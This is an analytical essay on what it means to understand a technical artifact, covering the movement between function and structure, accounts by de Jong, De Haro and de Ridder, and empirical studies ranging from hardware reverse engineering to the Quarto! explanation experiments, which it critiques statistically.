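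| | Door buzzer | MRI scanner | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure X | coil, arm, contact | main magnet, correcting coils, gradient system | superconducting circuits, control electronics, cooling system |
| Phenomenon P | rapid vibration of the arm | magnetic signal from the body's protons, and the resulting image | tunneling, superposition and entanglement |
| Direct aim a | make a sound | produce medical images to a set standard | run quantum algorithms reliably |
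| Ultimate aim A | know that someone is at the door | examine the body non-invasively | solve problems that are intractable for ordinary computers |

The direct aim is close to what Chandrasekaran and Josephson call a device-centric function, and the ultimate aim is close to what they call an environment-centric one. De Jong and De Haro describe the phenomenon and the direct aim as two aspects of the same thing, since the direct aim is the phenomenon seen as something people want. The direct aim often only approximates the ultimate one. For example, a scanner can produce exactly the images its designers specified and still be of limited help to a doctor.

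A person has technological understanding of an artifact only if it is intelligible to them. De Jong and De Haro consider an artifact intelligible to someone who can recognize the characteristic consequences of operating it, without having to operate it. For example, an MRI scanner is intelligible to a radiologist who can predict how changing the magnetic fields and radio pulses will change the image.

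De Jong and De Haro use the quantum computer as an example of missing understanding. Physicists can explain superposition and entanglement, but when they wrote, nobody had built a large, reliable quantum computer that corrected its own errors. One obstacle was measuring the qubits, the machine's basic units of information, both precisely and fast enough to finish before they lost their quantum state. De Jong and De Haro argue that the open question was "Which X for which P for a?" rather than a scientific question about why some phenomenon occurs. A scientist has to explain the phenomenon at hand, whereas a designer can use a different one, and engineers have tried building quantum computers around several phenomena.

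This account makes understanding depend heavily on success. Its formal criterion says that people technologically understand an aim if they can realize it by using an artifact. But a team might have worked out every detail of a quantum computer and be waiting for the money to build it. It would be strange to say that the team will understand how to achieve its aim only once the machine is running. The less formal definition, which requires only recognizing how to achieve the aim, fits this case better.

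De Jong and De Haro also say that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding. Thompson's circuit seems to be a counterexample, because it does what he wanted but he didn't need to know how its cells did it. They could reply that letting an algorithm find a circuit isn't designing it, or that Thompson understood the search even if he didn't understand the circuit. With either reply, they would concede that a working artifact is not enough evidence that somebody understands its structure. The movement criterion accounts for both cases. The team can already move between function and structure on paper, but the fact that Thompson's circuit worked didn't make him able to do the same for it.

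### Understanding for design and for use

As de Jong and De Haro argue in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025), what counts as enough understanding depends on a person's role. They distinguish three contexts by what is already settled, and suggest testing people in each with different what-if questions:

- **Operation:** Both the aim and the artifact are settled. How does the weather affect my car, and how should I adjust my driving to stop in time?
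- **Design:** The aim is settled but the artifact is not. If we replaced the red laser in a measuring machine with a blue one, which has a shorter wavelength, how would its accuracy change?
- **Innovation:** Neither is settled. What else could this technology do? Somebody had to ask this before radar equipment could lead to the microwave oven.

A designer has to reason about how the structure produces the phenomenon. A user mainly needs to know what the artifact will achieve, and can send an email without knowing how a processor works. But some users need to know about structure too. De Jong and De Haro mention that crane drivers have to understand how the angle of the slings limits the load. If two equal slings share a weight W and each makes an angle θ with the horizontal, the tension in each is

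T = W/(2 sin θ)

Each sling carries about 0.58W at 60 degrees and the full W at 30 degrees. Two slings that can each hold one tonne can therefore lift about 1.7 tonnes at 60 degrees but only one tonne at 30. The driver has to connect the arrangement of the slings with what the crane can safely lift, and so moves between structure and function, though only for a small part of the crane.

De Jong and De Haro hold that technological understanding *consists in* being able to answer what-if questions, and that it increases with the number and complexity of the questions a person can answer. For designers, this criterion is nearly equivalent to the movement criterion, because asking what a spring contributes is much like asking what would happen without it. For users, the two criteria can give different results, because a driver can answer every question about braking in the rain without being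 able to say what most of the car's parts do.

### How engineering compares with the sciences

De Regt and his coauthors sketch how researchers achieve understanding in nine disciplines, from theoretical physics to psychology and engineering. They find causal explanation in every discipline except mathematics. Researchers in most of the disciplines also value models they can visualize and reason about without exact calculations. Engineers, for example, use software that colors the parts of a building under the most stress, so they can see where it is weak without studying the numbers.

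De Regt originally held that understanding requires an intelligible *theory*. This suits physics better than neuroscience or biology, where researchers often build models without starting from a fundamental theory. De Regt and colleagues therefore suggest requiring an intelligible *representation* instead. This also fits artifacts better, since an engineer may understand a pump through a diagram.

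Unlike the sciences, engineering deals primarily with artifacts, including ones that don't exist yet. Functional decomposition is one of its special skills, and only engineers, psychologists and life scientists give functional explanations. An astrophysicist who simulates a black hole tearing a star apart has to connect the model with the light that telescopes detect, but doesn't have to explain what the star is for. So the movement criterion can't be a general account of understanding. It is better seen as a special case of the ability to connect a representation with what it represents, where the person's representation has to include a purpose.

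The comparison is only weak evidence that de Regt's theory covers all these fields, because it was based on a deliberate search for practices that the theory could account for. Even so, the conclusion was that the theory applies beyond the physical sciences only in a more general form.

### Five test cases

Someone who has memorized a table of the phonograph's parts and functions can say what each part does and which parts serve each function, but not why those parts do the job or what would happen with a finer groove. The phonograph has 13 parts in de Ridder's kind of breakdown, and allowing just two possible changes to each part gives 3¹³ − 1, or almost 1.6 million, ways to alter the machine. Nobody could memorize a separate answer for each. Anyone who answers such questions reliably must be working them out from a much smaller number of connections, which is a good reason to say that they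 understand the machine.

Taxi drivers are skilled users who know what their cars will do in traffic, and de Jong and De Haro count this as understanding. By the movement criterion, though, a driver who can't say what a carburetor contributes doesn't understand the car. We can accept both verdicts, because the driver understands how to get passengers across town by car, while the criterion concerns understanding of the car itself. An excellent engineer may be a poor judge of how a car will behave on ice, so the driver's understanding isn't just a weaker version of the engineer's.

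A repairer might fix a silent buzzer by replacing one part after another until it buzzes. If a new coil fixes it, the repairer knows that the old coil was faulty, but not what a coil does. Still, after a hundred buzzers, the repairer may have learned which parts depend on which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people can grasp causes directly by manipulating things, and only later form a mental map of them. An unfamiliar model would be a good test of the repairer's understanding, because mechanics who understand engines can make sense of ones they have never seen. Another test would be to ask how to keep the fault from recurring. De Regt and colleagues regard "redesign utility", or usefulness for improving a design, as a quality that may matter only in explanations of engineering failures. Replacing parts at random provides very little of it.

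The wording of the criterion is also too narrow, because after years of practice the repairer might be able to predict the effect of any change without being able to put their reasons into words. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to being able to articulate reasons, whereas Stephen Grimm allows for inarticulate understanding. Grimm's view seems better for artifacts. A repairer who reliably picks the right part for a new purpose, and adjusts the others to suit it, shows as much command of the buzzer as someone who can explain how it works. "Say" in the three abilities should therefore mean "say or show".

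A physicist who knows every material property of a buzzer but not its purpose can predict the effect of any physical change but, as Polanyi argued, can't tell proper working from failure. For a buzzer, one sentence would fix this. Once told that it makes a sound to announce visitors, the physicist can work out what the coil and the arm contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which one person can pass on understanding to another if the listener already has the right concepts, as the physicist does. The person who memorized the table can't be helped so quickly.

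But one sentence wouldn't be enough to explain a complicated artifact. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of a microprocessor and knew that it ran Donkey Kong, but their methods didn't lead them to its adders and registers. To move between the function of a complicated artifact and its smallest parts, a person needs to know the sub-functions in between.

An airliner is more complicated still, and presumably no single person can explain all of it. It's therefore more sensible to apply the criterion level by level. If it required someone to move between the airliner's overall function and every valve and rivet, nobody would understand airliners, even though companies successfully build them. The chief engineer can connect the function of carrying passengers with the wings, engines and controls. A hydraulics specialist can connect the function of moving a control surface with particular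 pumps and valves. Each relies on colleagues for the rest, much as de Ridder's mechanical engineer relies on others to explain the strength of an alloy.

De Jong and De Haro's account doesn't settle whether the company as a whole understands the airliner, because it sets standards for a typical person in a role. The level-by-level answer works only if somebody also understands how the specialists' areas affect one another. With 20 systems, 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs might interact. For example, a heavier pump may need a stronger bracket, and both add weight that the wings have to lift.

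De Regt and colleagues' survey describes a case in which nobody covered a connection. Geomorphologists and engineers studied why one branch of a forked river may dry up, while geologists independently studied how rivers abandon their channels. Researchers recognized only early in this century that an unstable fork is an important part of how a river changes course, and the two groups still lack a common understanding. Experts can therefore each meet the criterion in their own area without meeting it as a group for the whole.

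### Is one kind of understanding ever enough?

The criterion seems to conflict with what de Ridder wrote in 2006. He said then that a top-down explanation provides behavioral understanding of an artifact and a bottom-up explanation provides structural understanding. He considered merging them into a single strategy because they go together so well, but decided that requiring every good explanation to include the physical details would be "too rigorous", since people often need to know only which components perform which sub-behaviors. Yet explaining *why* the parts realize a function requires those details. If the dissertation does contain the movement criterion, de Ridder seems to have required in 2007 what he had rejected as too rigorous in 2006.

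The obvious way to reconcile De Ridder's 2006 remark with the criterion Terfloth and colleagues propose is to distinguish adequate understanding from expert understanding. De Ridder was discussing what makes an explanation good enough for the person who asked, while Terfloth and colleagues present the ability to move between function and structure as a mark of experts. A museum visitor can learn enough from a top-down explanation of the phonograph without becoming an expert on it. De Ridder drew a similar line between what people need in everyday life and what engineers need.

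The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because both of de Ridder's strategies end by matching sub-behaviors with parts, which connects function and structure. The museum visitor can already say that the foil stores the marks, which is a modest movement between the two. But the visitor can't say why foil is suitable, or whether rubber would work instead. (It wouldn't, because it would spring back and lose the dents.) An explanation can therefore be independent of the physical realization and still give the visitor what they need, but it wouldn't be enough for someone choosing a replacement for the foil.

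Some difficulties remain even with this distinction. A metallurgist who knows everything about foil is an expert but may have no idea how a phonograph works, and the taxi driver is an expert too. De Jong and De Haro conclude that there are several kinds of technological expertise. If they are right, the movement criterion can describe only one kind, which is expertise in how an artifact's structure serves its function. Designers need this kind, and so does anyone who has to repair or adapt an unfamiliar machine.

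"Adequate" and "expert" are also not points on a single scale. *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) argues that we judge understanding by two independent standards, how accurately it represents the world and what it enables a person to do. Triewald believed that steam was moist air, but he could explain the cycle of the Newcomen engine in detail. A modern student may know what steam is but be unable to say why the operator injects cold water. Triewald does better by the movement criterion because it mainly measures ability. Under that criterion, a mistaken belief matters only when it leads to a wrong answer, as Triewald's would if someone asked how strongly the engine would pull with hot air in the cylinder instead of steam.

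Finally, even someone with both of de Ridder's kinds of understanding may not meet the criterion. His two strategies connect an artifact's structure with its behavior, and he leaves the question of which behavior is the proper one to a theory of functions. A person could trace the phonograph's operation from the foil up to the reproduced voice and back down, and still not know whether people used it to take dictation or to entertain guests. This person meets the criterion if "function" means reproducing sound, but if it means the purpose that the sound served, they also need to know something about the people who used the machine.

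## Experiments on connecting function and structure

If the movement criterion is right, experts should move between an artifact's function and its structure more easily than novices, which researchers can test. Teachers and manual writers also need to know whether people understand an artifact better when an explanation connects its function and structure for them. Comparing experts with novices can't settle this, because experts have had years of practice and may make the connections only because they already understand the artifact. Researchers instead have to give different explanations to comparable people and then test their understanding.

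### Programmers, aquarium keepers and a sewing machine

A program has no physical parts, but its code corresponds to an artifact's structure and the problem it solves corresponds to the artifact's function. In 1987, the psychologist Nancy Pennington published research on how professional programmers understand code. In one study, 80 programmers read short pieces of programs, and in another, 40 studied and modified longer ones. They tended to work out how the code runs before they worked out how it relates to the problem it solves. According to Terfloth and colleagues' summary of this research, programmers who understand a program well also cross-reference the two. For example, a programmer may see that a loop adds up a column of numbers and that the total is a company's weekly wage bill, and so know where to look in the code when the company starts paying for overtime.

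In 2023, Kallia found a similar difference among people learning to program. Successful programmers linked what the code does to the goals of the problem, while struggling students concentrated on details of the code.

In 2004, Cindy Hmelo-Silver and Merav Green Pfeffer compared what schoolchildren, trainee teachers and aquarium experts knew about aquariums. They interviewed each person and classified what people said and drew as structure, behavior or function. Novices mostly mentioned things they could see, such as the fish, whereas experts combined all three categories. For example, an expert might say that bacteria in the filter convert ammonia from the fish's waste, which keeps the water safe. An aquarium is only partly an artifact, since nobody designed the fish or the bacteria, but its owner chooses and arranges them for a purpose.

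These studies show that people who understand a system well tend to connect its function and structure, but not which comes first. Cross-referencing the two might help a programmer understand a program, or it might become easy once the programmer has understood the program by other means.

Naomi Miyake's 1986 study comes closer to showing understanding as it develops. Miyake recorded pairs of people trying to work out how a sewing machine makes a stitch. In *Constructive interaction*, O'Malley, Draper and Riley describe the method as recording two people while they try to better understand something neither fully understands by discussing it. Because the partners must talk to each other, researchers can follow reasoning that a person working alone would not say aloud.

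A sewing machine is a good subject because each answer about how it works raises another question. The needle pushes a loop of thread down through the cloth, and a second thread has to pass through the loop to lock the stitch. The next question is how the second thread gets through, since it is wound on a bobbin. A rotating hook catches the loop and carries it all the way around the bobbin. This raises the question of how the loop gets past whatever holds the bobbin in place. It can do so because the bobbin sits loosely in a case, with enough room around it for the thread. According to Terfloth and colleagues, the pairs in Miyake's study reached a deep understanding by repeatedly identifying a function and then questioning the mechanism behind it.

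This is movement between function and structure, one level at a time. But anyone curious about a machine would probably do the same, whether or not it helps. Miyake had no comparison group that studied only the parts or only their functions, so the study can't show whether the movement helps.

### Removing a watermark from an unknown circuit

*An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2020) observed people who had to find a function in an unfamiliar structure and then change it. The researchers chose eight cybersecurity students for their high marks in a 14-week training course. The students received a list of a circuit's 4,653 components and their connections, but not the components' names or the modules they belonged to. The circuit contained a watermark, a hidden signature that lets the owner prove that someone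 has copied the design. The students had to produce a working copy without the watermark.

Becker and colleagues divided the work into three phases. The students first searched the pattern of connections for components that could belong to the watermark, and there were 50 of these. They then worked out what the candidates did, which showed that 30 of them really carried the watermark. Finally, they altered those 30. On average, the students spent 12 percent of their time on the first phase, 58 percent on the second and 30 percent on the third. The times of the fastest and slowest students were as follows:

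| Phase | Fastest student | Slowest student |
|---|---|---|
| Find candidates from the structure | 20 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Work out what the candidates do | 111 minutes | 228 minutes |
| Remove the watermark | 37 minutes | 116 minutes |

All eight students succeeded. So did a professional with five years of experience, who took 162 minutes, slightly less than the fastest student.

The fastest student was no better a programmer than the slowest, with only 47 percent of scripts free of syntax errors against the slowest student's 73 percent. But the fastest student divided the problem into parts and was already considering how to remove the watermark while still working out how to read it. The slowest student began the second phase without a clear plan and spent about 70 minutes stuck on a problem that the fastest solved in ten.

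The students took far longer to go from structure to function than to search the structure. This fits the view that connecting structure and function is the difficult part of understanding an artifact. The students had the original paper on the watermarking method, so they knew what they were looking for. Jonas and Kording did without this advantage when they tried the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor.

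Everyone went through the phases in the same order, but the way the researchers defined the phases makes this less informative. They considered the first phase complete once a student's script had accessed all 50 candidates, and the last complete once the student had altered the 30 that mattered. A student could hardly have finished these in the opposite order. The comparison of strategies includes only two people, so it can't show that thinking ahead made the fastest student fast.

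Differences in mental ability might explain the times instead. The fastest student had the highest score for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and work with it. Speed in processing visual information showed no similar pattern. But Becker and colleagues had too few students to test this statistically. In *REVERSIM*, Becker, Wiesen and Walendy (2023) later gave simplified tasks to 170 novices and intermediates and found that people who processed information faster did better.

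### Feeling that one understands a device

The circuit task had a clear test of success, because the watermark was either gone or still there. It would be much easier to ask people how well they understand an artifact, but their answers are unreliable. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overrate their understanding of everyday devices, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

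1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question about each mechanism and read an expert's explanation of it.
5. They rated their understanding again.

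Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found this overestimation for devices again in three studies with 607 people in total.

One possible reason is that people mistake knowing a device's function, or how to operate it, for knowing how it works inside. Rozenblit and Keil found some support for this. The illusion seemed slightly larger for devices than for natural phenomena such as tides, which have no function to confuse with their mechanism, but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

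Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this explanation directly. They asked 329 students to rate how well they understood how each of 41 devices works. Half of the students saw pictures of the whole devices, and the other half saw the same devices opened up or taken apart. The first group's ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7, and the second group's averaged 4.22. Seeing the parts lowered the average rating for every device except a spray bottle, where it made almost no difference.

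The pictures might have lowered the ratings just by showing people parts they didn't recognize, so Zemla and Corral used no pictures in a second experiment, with 381 students. Before rating how well they understood each device, some students judged a statement about an unrelated mechanism, such as how scars heal, and others judged a statement about an unrelated purpose, such as why people use alarm clocks. The average rating was 4.84 after statements about mechanisms, 5.10 after statements about purposes, and 5.11 among students who saw no statements. Because the last two averages are almost the same, people may think about function by default when asked how well they understand a device.

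The difference in the second experiment was less than a quarter of the difference in the first, which suggests that unfamiliar parts had a large effect of their own. The questions about mechanisms were also harder, so they could have lowered students' confidence in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, a study of the illusion itself, gives some support to this possibility. It reports that people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms, even though the attempt had not tested what they knew about snow.

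High ratings aren't always mistaken. As Zemla and Corral point out, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry the sound. Someone who can connect a phone may reasonably claim to understand how the speaker works. But Rozenblit and Keil had shown their participants an example of a detailed explanation beforehand, so those participants had less reason to misread the question.

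The illusion fits the movement criterion well. Someone can know what a zipper is for and recognize its teeth and slider, yet discover only when asked to explain it that they don't know how the slider makes the teeth lock. They lack the connection between the parts and the function. An experiment on explanations therefore has to test what people can do afterward, whether or not it also asks if they feel they understand.

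### Which side people explain first

Before running such an experiment, Terfloth and colleagues recorded people explaining the board game Quarto! without special instructions, and most started with the game's structure. Quarto! has a board of 16 squares and 16 pieces. Each piece is tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow, and every combination occurs exactly once. A player wins by completing a line of four pieces that share at least one of these properties. The game is difficult because each player chooses the piece that the opponent has to place next.

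In the 2023 study, Terfloth and colleagues sorted what the explainers and their listeners said into two categories, "Architecture" and "Relevance", which correspond roughly to structure and function. Architecture covered the pieces, the board and the rules, and Relevance covered strategy, what makes the game interesting and how it feels to play. The coders marked 605 passages as Architecture and 273 as Relevance.

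The researchers also analyzed ten of the interviews in which explainers watched their recordings and gave their reasons. Of the 28 reasons for talking about structure at the beginning, 26 concerned the explainer's own plan rather than what the listener seemed to need. Nine of the 17 reasons for turning to purpose later concerned the listener's needs. For example, one listener couldn't see why anyone would choose a piece for an opponent who might win with it, so the explainer had to talk about strategy.

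Purpose can influence an explanation before the explainer mentions it. One explainer spent a long time describing how the pieces resembled each other, and said afterward that finding similarities was the point of the game. Someone counting passages would classify this as talk about structure, although the explainer chose the details because of their purpose.

The programmers Pennington studied also tended to understand the code before the problem it solved. But in 2023, McCarthy and Keil found that adults prefer explanations that describe an artifact's function before its mechanism. Terfloth and colleagues suggest that function is easier to take in but can produce a superficial feeling of understanding, and that starting with structure gives the listener something to connect the function to.

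That may be right, but the Quarto! explanations have a simpler explanation. The listeners already knew what a board game is for, so the explainers could skip its most general function and go straight to the pieces. An explanation of a door buzzer that started with the coil and the contact would probably just confuse someone who had never heard of doorbells. The explainers also had no game on the table, so they had to describe pieces they could otherwise have shown. Neither what people prefer nor what they do spontaneously shows which order helps listeners more.

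### Three ways of explaining Quarto!

The 2026 experiment tested whether the content of an explanation affects what listeners can do. Terfloth and colleagues trained five student assistants to explain Quarto! in three ways. A structure-focused explanation covered mainly the pieces, board and rules, with just enough about purpose to make sense. A purpose-focused explanation covered mainly goals and strategy. A connected explanation gave structure and purpose about equal time and was supposed to point out how the game's design makes particular strategies possible. Each assistant used all three kinds. The listeners were students who didn't know the game and believed the explainer was another participant.

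The explainers did what they had been trained to do, at least as far as the balance of content is concerned:

| | Structure-focused | Purpose-focused | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners tested | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| Explainer's talk about structure | 71.7% | 26.0% | 44.4% |
| Explainer's talk about purpose | 5.9% | 57.1% | 38.7% |
| Average length of conversation | 266 seconds | 514 seconds | 455 seconds |

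(The remaining talk was mostly filler and small talk.)

Afterward, the 104 listeners took a test that measured two forms of understanding separately. Comprehension, or knowing *that*, means knowing facts about the game. Listeners showed it by accepting or rejecting 25 statements about structure and purpose. Enabledness, or knowing *how*, means being able to apply this knowledge. To test it, listeners were shown six pictures of game situations and had to choose the right answer for each from three to eight options.

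Terfloth and colleagues expected structure-focused explanations to be better for comprehension, purpose-focused ones to be better for knowing how, and connected ones to be best for both. The results were different:

- **Comprehension:** The three groups did not differ significantly (p = .500).
- **Knowing how, three groups:** The difference was not significant either (p = .087).
- **Knowing how, connected explanations against the other two combined:** Listeners who had heard connected explanations did better (p = .030, partial eta squared .045).

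A p-value of .030 means that a difference at least this large would occur in about 3 percent of such experiments if the kind of explanation had no effect. The partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, means that the kind of explanation accounted for about 4.5 percent of the variation in scores.

Terfloth and colleagues suggest that people can learn facts about the game from either its structure or its function, but have to combine the two to choose a good move. For example, a player has to know that a hollow piece is available, that three hollow pieces are already in a line, and that giving the opponent a fourth would lose the game. This explanation is plausible, although the researchers hadn't predicted that only "knowing how" would improve.

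They also conclude that teachers who want students to be able to use an artifact should connect its structure with its purpose. This may take training, since a 2011 study by Frederik and colleagues found that even experienced teachers had trouble telling structural properties and functions apart. They advise developers of AI systems to test not only whether people understand explanations but also whether the explanations enable them to make informed decisions.

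### How strong is the evidence?

The positive result depends on combining two groups. Terfloth and colleagues justify this partly by their original prediction and partly by the two groups' similar scores, which they knew only after seeing the data. When they compared the groups in pairs, connected explanations did significantly better than purpose-focused ones before correcting for multiple comparisons (p = .020) but not after (p = .064). Connected explanations were not significantly better than structure-focused ones (p = .156). So the experiment doesn't show that connecting the two sides is better than explaining structure alone, although Terfloth and colleagues say in their discussion that it was better than both alternatives.

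The researchers also tested comprehension and knowing how separately. The simplest correction for running two tests is to double the p-value, which would raise .030 to .060, above the usual limit of .05.

Another problem is that the result depends on excluding two of more than a hundred participants. Terfloth and colleagues left them out because they had failed a question that checks whether participants are reading the questionnaire. This is normal and reasonable, since careless answers provide little evidence about an explanation. But when the researchers included these two people, the advantage was no longer significant (p = .111), so the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

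The scale for knowing how had a reliability of only .49. Reliability measures how consistently the questions on a scale rank people, and researchers usually want at least .7. Terfloth and colleagues argue that an unreliable scale hides differences, so the real effect is probably larger than the one they found. The standard correction divides the observed difference by the square root of the reliability. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations, so the corrected figure would be

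0.46 / √0.49 = 0.46 / 0.7 ≈ 0.66

This reasoning would be sound if they had measured the difference in a very large group. But in a small study with a noisy test, a difference often reaches significance only because chance has exaggerated it, so the true effect could be smaller than 0.46 as well as larger. It is also unclear whether the scale measures a single ability, because it has only six questions and the answers to them correlate weakly.

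Conversation length alone probably does not explain the scores. Structure-focused conversations were only a little over half as long as the others, so their listeners had less time to learn. But purpose-focused conversations were about as long as connected ones, and their listeners did no better than the structure-focused group, while listeners to connected conversations did well.

The lack of a difference in comprehension is also weak evidence. Many listeners got nearly everything right, which left little room for one group to do better than another. The statements about structure and purpose also did not form separate scales in the analysis, so the researchers had to use a single score. A structure-focused group that knew more about the pieces and less about strategy could have scored the same as a purpose-focused group with the opposite strengths.

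### Is strategy the function of a game?

Even a strong result for Quarto! might not apply to technical artifacts. Kroes and Meijers wanted to limit the term to things that one can't understand without considering their material. One can play Quarto! with pencil and paper by writing four letters for each piece, so by this test it resembles money more than a car engine. Its "structure" consists largely of rules, which people make and could change by agreement.

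Strategy also differs from the game's function. People play Quarto! for enjoyment, and strategy is a way of using the game well, so in Vermaas and Houkes's terms it belongs to a use plan. Similarly, advice to move a blow-dryer around while rubbing the hair is useful but doesn't explain what a blow-dryer is for. The category "Relevance" deliberately covers more than function, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about function.

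The two categories can also be hard to tell apart. Two examples from the papers state the same rule but are classified differently. In the 2026 paper, an explainer says that the game is interesting because each player decides which piece the opponent places next, which counts as talk about purpose. In the 2023 paper, an explainer says that whoever starts has to hand the other player a piece, which counts as talk about structure. The 2023 study's two main coders agreed well after training (.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but three people who used the coding manual without knowing the theory agreed less well (.53).

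The explainers also found it hard to separate structure from function, seemingly because it is difficult to keep describing a game without mentioning how to play it. Among those who were supposed to concentrate on structure, the share of relevant talk about structure fell from 96 percent at the start to 82 percent by the last third.

### Does switching sides more often help?

Terfloth and colleagues counted how often consecutive remarks switched between function and structure. Conversations with more switches did not lead to significantly better scores on any measure (all correlations were below .17), although one might expect them to if understanding is the ability to move between the two. Among the 33 connected explanations, how much the explainer talked about structure at the beginning also made no detectable difference, but a group this small would reveal only a strong relationship.

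This result doesn't refute the movement criterion, which concerns what a person who understands an artifact can do, not how often an explainer changes the subject. An explainer could switch subjects twice without connecting them, by mentioning that the pieces are hollow or solid, then that the game gets harder toward the end, then that the board has 16 squares. Another could say in a single remark that every piece has four properties, so a player has to check each line for four different threats before handing over a piece. That remark shows the listener why the pieces' design matters for winning.

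Researchers would have to count remarks like the second explainer's to test how much connections matter. Terfloth and colleagues trained their explainers to make such remarks, but their coding recorded only whether people were talking about structure or purpose. It confirms that the connected explanations were balanced, but not that they contained connections. These explanations began mostly with structure, and from the middle third on they contained about as much talk of purpose as the purpose-focused ones. Their listeners might have done better because they heard a thorough description of the pieces, then plenty of advice on strategy, and made the connections themselves.

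The test would have to change too. Choosing a good answer in a pictured game situation shows that a listener can use the game, which de Jong and De Haro would count as understanding for operation. The movement criterion also requires the listener to say what a part contributes and what would happen if it changed. A researcher could ask what would happen if all the pieces were solid. The remaining three properties allow only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different pieces, so the 16 pieces would form identical pairs. Players would also have one fewer property to watch, which would probably make it harder to win and easier to avoid giving away a winning piece. A listener who had only memorized the rules and some advice on strategy would have trouble working out these effects.
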